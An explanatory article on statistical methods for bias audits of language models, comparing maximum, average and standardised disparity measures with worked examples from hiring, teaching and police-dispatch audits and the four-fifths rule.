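# Measuring the largest group disparities in bias audits of language models

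## How a bias audit compares many groups

A bias audit tests whether a language model treats people differently because of their sex, religion, race, origin or a similar characteristic. The auditor gives the model the same kind of task many times, varies the person it concerns, and compares the answers. Auditors often study hiring, because companies already use language models to screen applicants, but auditors have also examined lending, medical triage and pain treatment.

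In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés they sent to employers in Boston and Chicago drew 50% more callbacks with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used the same design but replaced the employers with language models.

### The parts of an audit

An audit starts with a task, such as deciding whom to interview, and a set of test cases called items, such as résumés or patient histories. The auditor adds a group marker to each item, which is text that indicates the person's group. Muslim and Christian, for example, are groups within the attribute religion, and K is the number of groups in an attribute. The outcome is what the auditor records from the model's answer, such as a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or the probability that the model gives to the word "yes".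 A run is one answer to one prompt. The group average is the mean outcome over a group's items and runs, such as the share invited to interview. Terms vary between papers. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) calls the attribute a "sensitive attribute", the group a "protected group" and the marker an "identity term".

The marker can be a stated label or a cue from which the model must infer the group, most often a name. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested both in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decision questions with slots for age, race and gender, then filled these with every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders, giving 9,450 prompts. In a second version, a name replaced the race and gender labels. Claude 2.0, the model they tested, favoured women,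 non-binary people and non-white people. The effects for race and non-binary gender were larger with labels than with names.

The choice of marker can reverse a result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled the user's race by name, stated label, dialect or an earlier chat. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two markers gave gaps between Black and White users in opposite directions, with uncertainty ranges that did not overlap.

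A model may not infer a person's group from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to infer the user's race and allowed the answer "Unknown", Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users in over 99% of prompts with a label but in only 5% to 36% of prompts with a name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed names, pronouns and other hints throughout whole application files, and the models mostly identified the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time. A small gap in an audit that relies on names alone may therefore mean either that the model treats the groups equally or that it did not infer the group from the name. Names also cannot signal some attributes, such as age. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses characteristics instead of labels or names, such as "Person A prays namaz" to indicate that the person is Muslim.

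### Changing only the marker

A difference between the scores of real applicants from different groups does not establish bias, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues first compared scores for 801 people who had applied for teaching posts in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones, but it gave ratings of 4 or above to White applicants more often. The authors then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and had the models rate those. Because the versions differed only in race and sex, any systematic difference in ratings must come from how the model responds to those attributes. Most of the eight models tested rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

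The counterfactual design presents the same item with only the group marker changed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this design to 111 real résumés from information technology. They presented each résumé under names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to interview that person. They measured the share of candidates recommended for interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results average over the four.

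On a bare version of the task, four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real recruiter's prompt might contain: a company's name and location, a passage about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, gaps reached up to 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the four, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's culture text and they could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out brief reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Wherever gaps emerged, they favoured Black over White candidates and female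 over male candidates.

Because the résumé stays the same, the design also reveals contradictions between individual decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, from a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. It described the government background as transferable for Williams and as a drawback for Baker. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the marker. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them, so an auditor who read only the explanations would not have found the bias.

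A gap of 12 points is a result for a particular model with a particular prompt, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a property of language models in general. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles through each of 14 models and found smaller gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or one of at most 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Their prompts gave the firm, the job title and the place, but no culture text and no demand for selectivity, so the results are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and triage, with names as the only marker. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

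The design fails if something besides the marker changes. Human raters gave the questions in the public dataset released with *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. Yet *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the content of the dataset's prompts varies systematically with the demographic attributes, and that some prompts switch the person's pronouns halfway through. Raters who score questions one by one are unlikely to notice differences between versions.

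Whether the model sees the versions together also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates with identical content and different names, and allowed ties. The models tied all four every time, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether race affects the models' rankings.

The counterfactual design also misses some kinds of unfairness. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that swapping terms in one group's texts misses harm that arises because real texts from different groups differ in more complex ways. For example, a screening system that deleted names and pronouns before judging applications would show no gap between versions that differ only in those terms, even if it treated the groups' actual applications unfairly.

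### Which groups to compare

Two groups have only one gap to report, but with more groups the auditor has to choose what to compare with what. Czarnowska and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on social bias in language technology and sorted the existing measures by this choice.

An audit can compare every group with a single reference group. Tamkin and colleagues used a 60-year-old white man as the reference. They chose white and male because these groups have been historically privileged, and 60 for statistical convenience. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models pain cases under eight identities (four races, two sexes) and compared seven of them with the White male version of the same case. With K groups, this method needs only K − 1 comparisons, but any error in the reference group's average affects all of them. If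 that average is 5 points too low by chance, every other group appears 5 points better treated than it is. The reference can also be chosen from the results. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

An audit can also compare each group with the mean of all group averages, which treats no group as the norm and requires K comparisons for K groups. Liang and colleagues apply a related standard to generated text, measuring how far a model's rates of mentioning different groups depart from equal shares.

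The auditor can also compare every group with every other. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2},$$

because each of the K groups has K − 1 partners and this count includes every pair twice. Two groups make 1 pair, five make 10, and ten make 45. Ten is a realistic number: Czarnowska and colleagues list ten groups under religion, from atheism to Taoism, and 13 under disability, which make 78 pairs. If one treated all 135 combinations of age, race and gender in the prompts of Tamkin and colleagues as separate groups, there would be 9,045.

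### How far a group average strays by chance

A group average from a finite number of items is an estimate. Had the auditor drawn other résumés, the model would have invited a somewhat different share. The standard error is the typical distance between a group average and its true value that comes from finite data. For a yes-or-no outcome, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

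$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p is the observed share and n the number of items in the group. The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from a larger population of possible items. With a share of 50% and 100 résumés, it gives √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Since n stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many résumés.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from about 40% to 60%. If the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. When two group averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each group has a standard error of 5 points, the difference has a standard error of √(25 + 25), or about 7 points, so its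 95% interval extends about 14 points on either side of the observed difference.

### An invented audit with three attributes

Suppose a model decides whether to invite applicants to interview. For each group, the auditor draws 100 different résumés at random, adds the group's marker and runs each prompt once. No two groups share a résumé, so the group averages are independent. Many real audits reuse the same items across groups, which changes the error of a difference between groups. The shares invited are as follows.

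| Attribute | Groups (K) | Share invited, by group (%) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 49, 51 | 1 |
| Religion | 5 | 44, 48, 50, 52, 56 | 10 |
| National origin | 10 | 42, 45, 47, 49, 50, 50, 51, 53, 55, 58 | 45 |

The mean of the group averages is 50% in each row, and every average has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance could explain why the model appears to handle sex evenly and national origin badly. None of the 17 averages is more than 8 points from 50%, which is well within what chance allows for a single group of 100. The 16 points between the highest and lowest national origin averages do exceed the 14-point margin for a difference, but that margin applies to two groups picked before anyone saw the results, and these two are the furthest apart of 45 pairs. The "four-fifths" rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which flags a group whose selection rate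 is 80% or less of another's, would still flag groups in both national origin, where 42% against 58% is a ratio of 0.72, and religion, where 44% against 56% is a ratio of 0.79.

Seventeen numbers for one model are still readable, but an audit of ten models would produce 170. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) includes bar charts of the accuracy of three hypothetical spam filters, split by the language of the text and the age of its author. Even with three filters, it is hard to tell from the charts which one treats the groups most evenly. Developers may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models to choose from, so they need a summary number for each attribute, such as the largest deviation of any group from the average or the difference between the highest and lowest groups.

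Summaries of this sort bring in a second meaning of "bias", which Lum and colleagues call an overloaded term. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes both meanings. In law, impermissible bias concerns discrimination, such as a decision that treats someone less favourably than similar people because of race or sex. In statistics, bias is a systematic distortion of a result, unlike random error, which averages out. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased in the statistical sense but not the legal one. It is safest to keep "bias" for the unequal treatment of groups, and to call the amount by which a measure exceeds the true value on average its "overestimation". In these terms, Lum and colleagues showed that common measures of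 bias overestimate it.

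## Average and maximum measures of disparity

Lum and colleagues divide summary measures into those that depend only on the extreme groups and those that depend on how much all the groups vary. The choice matters because one model can treat groups more equally than another by one type of measure and less equally by the other.

### The measures and their formulas

Let $Y_k$ be the average of group $k$, and let $\bar{Y}$ be the mean of all $K$ group averages:

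$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k.$$

The maximum disparity is the highest group average minus the lowest:

$$\max_k Y_k - \min_k Y_k.$$

In the invented audit, the model invited 44%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 56% of applicants in the five religion groups, so the maximum disparity for religion is 56 − 44 = 12 points.

The maximum average bias is the largest absolute difference between any group's average and the mean of all group averages:

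$$\max_k \left|Y_k - \bar{Y}\right|.$$

For religion, the mean is 50%, and the groups at 44% and 56% are each 6 points from it, so the maximum average bias is 6 points. Instead of $\bar{Y}$, an auditor can also use another stated reference, such as the average of one chosen group, to measure differences.

If the highest group is a distance a above the mean and the lowest is a distance b below it, the maximum disparity is a + b and the maximum average bias is the larger of a and b. The maximum disparity is therefore at most twice the maximum average bias. It is exactly twice as large when the highest and lowest groups are equally far from the mean, which is true of all three invented attributes and of any attribute with only two groups.

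The mean absolute deviation averages the differences over all groups:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|Y_k - \bar{Y}\right|.$$

For religion this gives (6 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 6)/5 = 3.2 points.

The variance across groups squares the differences, which gives large ones extra weight:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Y_k - \bar{Y}\right)^2.$$

For religion, the variance is (36 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 36)/4 = 20. It is in squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret, so auditors can take the square root to get the standard deviation, here about 4.5 points. Lum and colleagues found no paper or software tool that used the variance to summarise disparities, but they favour it because its overestimation is easier to correct.

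The lowest-to-highest ratio divides the lowest group average by the highest:

$$\frac{\min_k Y_k}{\max_k Y_k}.$$

The ratio of the lowest group average to the highest is 1 when all groups have the same average. For religion, it is 44/56 = 0.79. Lum and colleagues list the inverse, which would be 1.27.

Finally, an auditor can report the share of groups or pairs flagged by some criterion, such as a ratio below 0.8, a gap above a fixed number of points, or a statistically significant difference. The table shows these measures for the invented audit.

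| Measure | Sex (2 groups) | Religion (5 groups) | National origin (10 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum disparity (points) | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Maximum average bias (points) | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Variance across groups (squared points) | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Groups below 80% of the highest | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
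| Pairs with a ratio below 0.8 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 45 |

Whether the model treats national-origin groups less equally than religious groups depends on the measure. The maximum disparity is a third larger for national origin, but the mean absolute deviation is only 6% larger. The share of groups below 80% of the highest is 20% for both, and the share of pairs with a ratio below 0.8 is slightly smaller for national origin, at 9% compared with 10% for religion.

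A share based on statistical significance depends on the size of the audit as well as the size of the gaps. With 100 résumés per group, two averages must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant, and none of the 10 religion pairs and only 1 of the 45 national origin pairs differ by that much. If the auditor had used 10,000 résumés per group and found the same averages, the threshold would fall to about 1.4 points, and all 10 religion pairs and 40 of the national origin pairs would be significant.

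*VIBE* (2026), an audit of 12 models that process speech, includes a count of this kind. DeSTA showed significant differences by accent or gender in 9 of 10 combinations of task and attribute, and every model did so in at least four. A count of zero should also be interpreted carefully, because the audit may have been too insensitive to detect disparities. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant result in 36 planned comparisons. To check that their audit could detect disparities, they planted some of known size in their data, and their measurements tracked the planted sizes.

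### Names vary between papers

None of these names is standard, and "maximum average bias" is especially unsettled. Lum and colleagues call that measure the "max absolute difference" and the maximum disparity the "max-min difference". *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), on hiring in Singapore, calls the highest group rate minus the lowest the "Normalised Demographic Performance Disparity". Other audits report Mean Absolute Bias and Maximum Difference Bias, computed on scores divided by the standard deviation across groups. Comparing two audits therefore requires comparing their formulas.

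Tan and colleagues also measured disparity against a fixed standard instead of against other groups. They took 100 neutral résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Each of 18 models then chose between a résumé with these additions and the neutral original. Since the additions had no bearing on the job, a fair model should prefer the altered résumé half the time. Tan and colleagues measured how far the altered résumés' average win rate over all groups was from 50%, and divided the result by 50%.

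This second measure can detect a penalty that falls on all groups equally. The measures in the table all miss such a penalty because they compare the groups only with one another. If each of the eight groups won only 30% of its comparisons with the neutral résumé, the maximum disparity and the mean absolute deviation would both be zero, because the groups would all have the same average. The deviation from the ideal would be |30 − 50|/50 = 0.4.

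### The case for a maximum and the case for an average

The best argument for using a maximum is that unequal treatment harms particular people, and fair treatment of other groups does not compensate them. If a model rejects qualified applicants from one religion, its equal treatment of the other nine does not help those applicants. A maximum also gives a simple guarantee. If the true maximum disparity is 5 points, no two groups differ by more than 5 points, whereas a mean absolute deviation of 5 points allows some pairs to differ by more.

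An average is also easy to dilute. Suppose a model invites 30% of one group and 50% of every other group. The mean absolute deviation is then

$$\frac{2d(K-1)}{K^2},$$

where d is the 20-point gap. It is 10 points with two groups, 3.6 with ten, and 0.8 with fifty. The disadvantaged group is no better off in the last case than in the first. An auditor who added groups that the model treats alike, by splitting a broad category into many narrow ones for instance, would lower the reported number without any change in the model. The maximum disparity stays at 20 points throughout.

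An average has the advantage of using data from every group. The maximum disparity among ten groups depends directly on only the highest and lowest group averages, so it reacts strongly to chance errors in those two groups. Averages can also overestimate disparity, but one unlucky sample affects them less. Suppose a different draw of résumés had put the highest national origin group at 63% instead of 58%, a shift of one standard error. The maximum disparity would rise by 31%, from 16 to 21 points, and the maximum average bias by 56%, from 8 to 12.5. The mean absolute deviation would rise by 18%, from 3.4 to 4.0.

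An average also reflects how widespread unequal treatment is. The table compares two invented models, each tested on ten groups. Model A invites 50% of applicants in nine groups and 30% in the tenth. Model B invites 40% in five groups and 60% in the other five.

| Measure | Model A: one outlier | Model B: two equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum disparity (points) | 20 | 20 |
| Maximum average bias (points) | 18 | 10 |
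| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 3.6 | 10 |
| Standard deviation across groups (points) | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Groups below 80% of the highest | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Both models have the same maximum disparity. Model A is nearly twice as unequal as model B by maximum average bias, because its nine similar groups keep the mean close to 50%, far from the tenth. Model B is nearly three times as unequal as model A by mean absolute deviation, because all its groups are 10 points from the mean. Which model is worse depends partly on the moral question of whether a severe disadvantage for a few outweighs a moderate one for many. It also depends on how many people belong to each group, which none of these formulas includes.

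Dividing the maximum average bias by the mean absolute deviation can distinguish the two patterns. The ratio is 1 when all groups are equally far from the mean, as in model B. It reaches its largest possible value, K/2, when a single group differs from others that are all alike, as in model A, where it is 18/3.6 = 5. For the invented national origin data, the ratio is 8/3.4, or about 2.4, which fits a gradual spread better than a single outlier.

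### Changes that cancel

Every measure in these tables depends only on the set of group averages, not on which group has which average. This becomes a problem when an auditor compares a model before and after a change. Suppose an update raises the lowest religion group from 44% to 56% and lowers the highest from 56% to 44%. The maximum disparity is still 12 points and the mean absolute deviation is still 3.2. To detect the swap, the auditor has to compare each group with its own earlier average. The changes are +12, −12 and three zeros, so their average is zero but their average absolute size is 4.8 points.

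Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 bias datasets. Quantisation stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. After correction for multiple tests, only 11.4% of the changes in overall bias scores were significant, and those changes were as likely to be improvements as deteriorations. Individual answers were much less stable. Even where the overall score had not changed significantly, quantisation changed 13% to 14% of answers on two datasets and 21% on a third.

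The changes also differed between groups. One of the datasets, BBQ, contains questions that do not give enough information for an answer, so the unbiased response is "cannot tell". Averaged over all models, quantisation lowered the rate of biased answers by 1.1% for questions about short people and raised it by 1.6% for questions about men. In the quantised versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the rate fell by 10.3% and rose by 7%, respectively. The largest fall for short people was 14.1%, in one version of that model, and the largest rise for men was 18.6%, in a version of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

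According to the paper's introduction, the two extremes occurred in the same model, but in its detailed results they occurred in different models. The averages for Qwen 2.5 14B are therefore better evidence that one model can become less biased towards one group and more biased towards another. The extremes are also the largest changes among many combinations of group, model and quantisation method, so their size is probably partly due to chance. Neither point affects the main finding, because individual answers changed across whole datasets.

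### Pooling attributes into one score

Some audits combine several attributes into a single score per model. In the invented audit, the maximum disparities for sex, religion and national origin are 2, 12 and 16 points. Their average is 10 points, which is five times the figure for sex and well below the figure for national origin.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, show what pooling can hide in real results. They asked 11 models to rate the priority of emergency call transcripts from 1 (no police response) to 5 (immediate specialised response). They wrote 15 scenarios in English and Mandarin Chinese, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. Each scenario had two versions that differed in one detail. For religious appearance and race, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black man, and the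 other did not. For gender, one version had a woman where the other had a man.

For each scenario and language, Guey and colleagues subtracted the average priority of one version from that of the other. They then averaged the absolute values of these differences over all scenarios and languages to get one score per model. This score resembles a mean absolute deviation, but it averages over pairs of transcripts rather than over groups. The scores ranged from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the separate results for four of the models.

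| Model | Pooled score | Religious appearance | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.167 | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

UI-TARS has a lower pooled score than Claude but responded more strongly to race. Mistral Large has the second-lowest pooled score of the 11 models, at 0.078, because it barely responded to gender or race. On religious appearance, however, it scored 0.203, slightly above the average of 0.193 for all models. A police department concerned mainly with the treatment of Muslims could choose Mistral for its low pooled score and get a model slightly worse than average on religious appearance.

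Pooling over languages had a similar effect. The score for gender was about twice as high in Mandarin as in English (0.154 against 0.079), and the score for race was about twice as high in English (0.109 against 0.055). These differences mostly cancelled in the overall scores, which were 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin.

A single scenario can also dominate a pooled score. In one call, a man with a backpack stands near a monument for 30 minutes. Claude gave this call a priority 1.667 levels lower in English and 2 levels lower in Mandarin when the man appeared Muslim. These two differences, out of 30, make up more than half of Claude's pooled score. They also go against the stereotype an auditor might expect, but the pooled score hides their direction because it uses absolute values. Without absolute values, opposite effects would cancel. For example, averaged over all models, Islamic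 appearance raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag on the subway by 0.385 levels in English and lowered that of the monument call by 0.233.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. In the six scenarios with violence in progress, the average difference was 0.015 levels, because nearly every model gave both versions the same high priority. In the nine more ambiguous scenarios, it was 0.207. Guey and colleagues could have produced almost any pooled score between these values by changing the proportion of violent scenarios. *VIBE* contains similar evidence for speech models, whose average bias score was about 2 when they reviewed job candidates and about 14 when they gave advice.

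Reporting the worst attribute for each model, such as 0.433 for Claude and 0.050 for Llama, avoids the dilution of averaging but reintroduces the weaknesses of a maximum. The scores for each attribute here also depend on only five scenarios. Publishing the separate results is worthwhile because it takes only three numbers per model instead of one, and readers cannot recover those results from a pooled score.

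### The four-fifths rule and Local Law 144

US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages that group. The rule flags at least one group whenever the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is below 0.8.

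The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule in both directions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant. The invented religion data fit this second exception because their 12-point gap is within the 14-point margin for two groups of 100.

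A ratio is useful because it adjusts for how selective a process is. A gap of 5 points matters more when an employer invites 10% of one group and 5% of another (a ratio of 0.5) than when it invites 95% and 90% (a ratio of 0.95). But the ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. An employer that invites 10% and 5% rejects 90% and 95%, and dividing the lower rejection rate by the higher gives 0.95 instead of 0.5 for the same decisions.

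The federal rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, and its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

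New York City uses the same kind of ratio. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that screen job candidates or employees up for promotion, and leaves the calculations to city rules. The section *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP (2023), described these calculations as consistent with the federal section that contains the four-fifths rule. The city's rule sets no minimum ratio.

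The rule includes worked examples that show how unstable such ratios can be. In the first, a tool screened 2,571 applicants. The lowest ratio, 0.789, was for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from below the federal threshold to 0.90, well above it.

In the second example, the tool scored 168 applicants. The 16 Hispanic or Latino men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men had the same rate, 75%, which was the highest of any group. If the fourth man in the smaller group had also scored above the median, that group's rate would have been 100%. With the other rates unchanged, every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter, including the ratio for Hispanic or Latino men, from 1.00 to 0.75.

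The rule partly addresses this problem by letting auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that they explain why and still report its size and selection rate. They could exclude the 17 women in the first example, who make up 0.7% of the applicants, but not the four men in the second, who make up 2.4%. Chance error depends on the number of people in a group, which a percentage threshold does not control. Lum and colleagues also object that excluding small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

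Both worked examples also use records of real applicants, so a low ratio may reflect differences between the applicants and not the tool.

### Do average gaps predict who gets selected?

All the measures so far summarise group averages, but an employer ranks the candidates and hires from the top. Suppose a model scores three candidates from group A at 90 each, and three from group B at 95, 95 and 80. Both groups average 90, so the gap between their averages is zero, but an employer with two vacancies would fill both from group B.

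Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how often this problem arises. They had ten models score résumés for fit with one of four jobs and grade English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The name on each résumé signalled one of eight combinations of race and sex. The researchers then simulated many rounds of selection in which the highest-scoring candidates won a fixed number of places. They compared each group with a reference group, white men for the résumés and native speakers for the essays, and checked whether the gap in average scores predicted the gap in selection rates.

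Cyberey and colleagues found that the gap in average scores was strongly correlated with the gap in selection rates for essays (0.89) but only weakly for résumés (0.13), where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. When they considered only qualified candidates, the correlations were 0.70 for essays and −0.02 for résumés. Some models gave a group and white men almost the same average résumé scores, yet selected them at clearly different rates.

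The likely reason is how the scores were distributed. Essay scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle. Résumé scores bunched near the top with a long tail of low values, so a few very low scores could shift a group's average without affecting who won the places. Small differences near the top decided that, but they hardly affected the average.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's candidate does. In the example with scores of 90, 95 and 80, group A's candidate scores higher in three of the nine pairs and group B's in six, so the result is 3/9 − 6/9 = −0.33. The negative value correctly indicates that group A is at a disadvantage. Across both tasks, this measure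 had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the gaps in selection.

Some of that success is to be expected, because the measure uses the same ranking that decides the simulated selections. The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and mostly small. Neither limitation makes the average gap a better measure, since it failed on the résumé task under the same conditions. A maximum disparity computed from average scores would have the same weakness, since it is the largest of those gaps. For a tool that ranks candidates, the auditor should therefore simulate the selection and use the share of each group selected as the group average. The choice of measure also affects purchasing decisions. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness on the résumé task, the average gap often placed models with more unequal selections ahead of more equal ones.

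## Scores divided by the spread between groups

Raw gaps are hard to compare between tasks that use different scales. A gap of half a level is large if a model chooses between texts at three levels of difficulty, but small if it writes texts for anyone from a young child to an expert. Some auditors therefore standardise the group averages before summarising them, by dividing each group's distance from the mean by the standard deviation across groups. This puts every task on the same scale, but removes the size of the gap from the result.

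### An audit of models as teachers

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) introduced two standardised measures, Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*. They told nine models to teach a student from a stated group, such as a Hispanic student or a low-income student. The 27 groups covered six attributes: race or ethnicity, sex or gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. Most of the analysis concerns three of the models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

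In one task, the model saw explanations of the same subject at several levels of difficulty and chose one for the student. The material included 3,555 news stories for English learners, each written at three levels, and maths problems at five levels. The group average was the mean level chosen. In the other task, the model wrote its own explanation, and Weissburg and colleagues estimated its US school grade with three readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length.

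The differences between groups were statistically significant for nearly every attribute, but their direction varied. GPT-4o chose harder news stories for male students than for female ones, in line with a common stereotype. It also chose harder stories for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, against the stereotype. In the explanations GPT-4o wrote itself, the difference by disability followed the stereotype. MAB and MDB do not reflect direction, so a reader needs the separate group scores to see which groups received harder text.

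Both measures also omit refusals. Llama refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for Black and Native American students, but in fewer than 20% for every other group. Weissburg and colleagues excluded these refusals from the data, so Llama's scores leave out what may be its most unequal behaviour. Guey and colleagues also excluded refusals from their bias scores for police dispatch, but reported the refusal rates separately.

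### The two formulas

Both measures start from a standardised score for each group:

$$Z_k = \frac{Y_k - \bar{Y}}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Y_k - \bar{Y}\right)^2}.$$

MAB is the mean absolute score, and MDB is the highest score minus the lowest:

$$\text{MAB} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|Z_k|, \qquad \text{MDB} = \max_k Z_k - \min_k Z_k.$$

For the five religion groups in the invented audit, the mean is 50% and σ is √(80/5) = 4 points. The group at 44% is 6 points below the mean, so its standardised score is −6/4 = −1.5. The five scores are −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which give an MAB of 0.8 and an MDB of 3.

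MAB is the mean absolute deviation divided by σ, and MDB is the maximum disparity divided by σ. Because σ grows as the groups move apart, it is itself a measure of disparity, so both scores divide one kind of disparity by another.

Income had the highest MAB of the six attributes in all three main models. In the conference version of the paper, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2025) report that MDB was highest for income and disability, and that both measures were lowest for sex or gender and for race or ethnicity.

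### Why the size of the gap cancels out

If an update to a model doubles every group's distance from the mean, the mean absolute deviation and the maximum disparity both double, but so does σ, so MAB and MDB stay the same. A model that invites 40% of applicants in five groups and 60% in five others has the same MAB (1) and MDB (2) as a model that invites 49.9% and 50.1%.

When an attribute has only two groups, each group's score is half the gap away from the mean, and σ is also half the gap, so the standardised scores are always 1 and −1. The MAB is therefore exactly 1 and the MDB exactly 2, however small the gap. If the gap is zero, both are undefined because the formulas divide zero by zero.

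With more groups, the scores can vary only within fixed limits:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}} \le \text{MAB} \le 1, \qquad 2 \le \text{MDB} \le \sqrt{2K}.$$

The limits follow because standardised scores add up to zero and their squares add up to K. The average of the squares is therefore 1. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so MAB cannot exceed 1.

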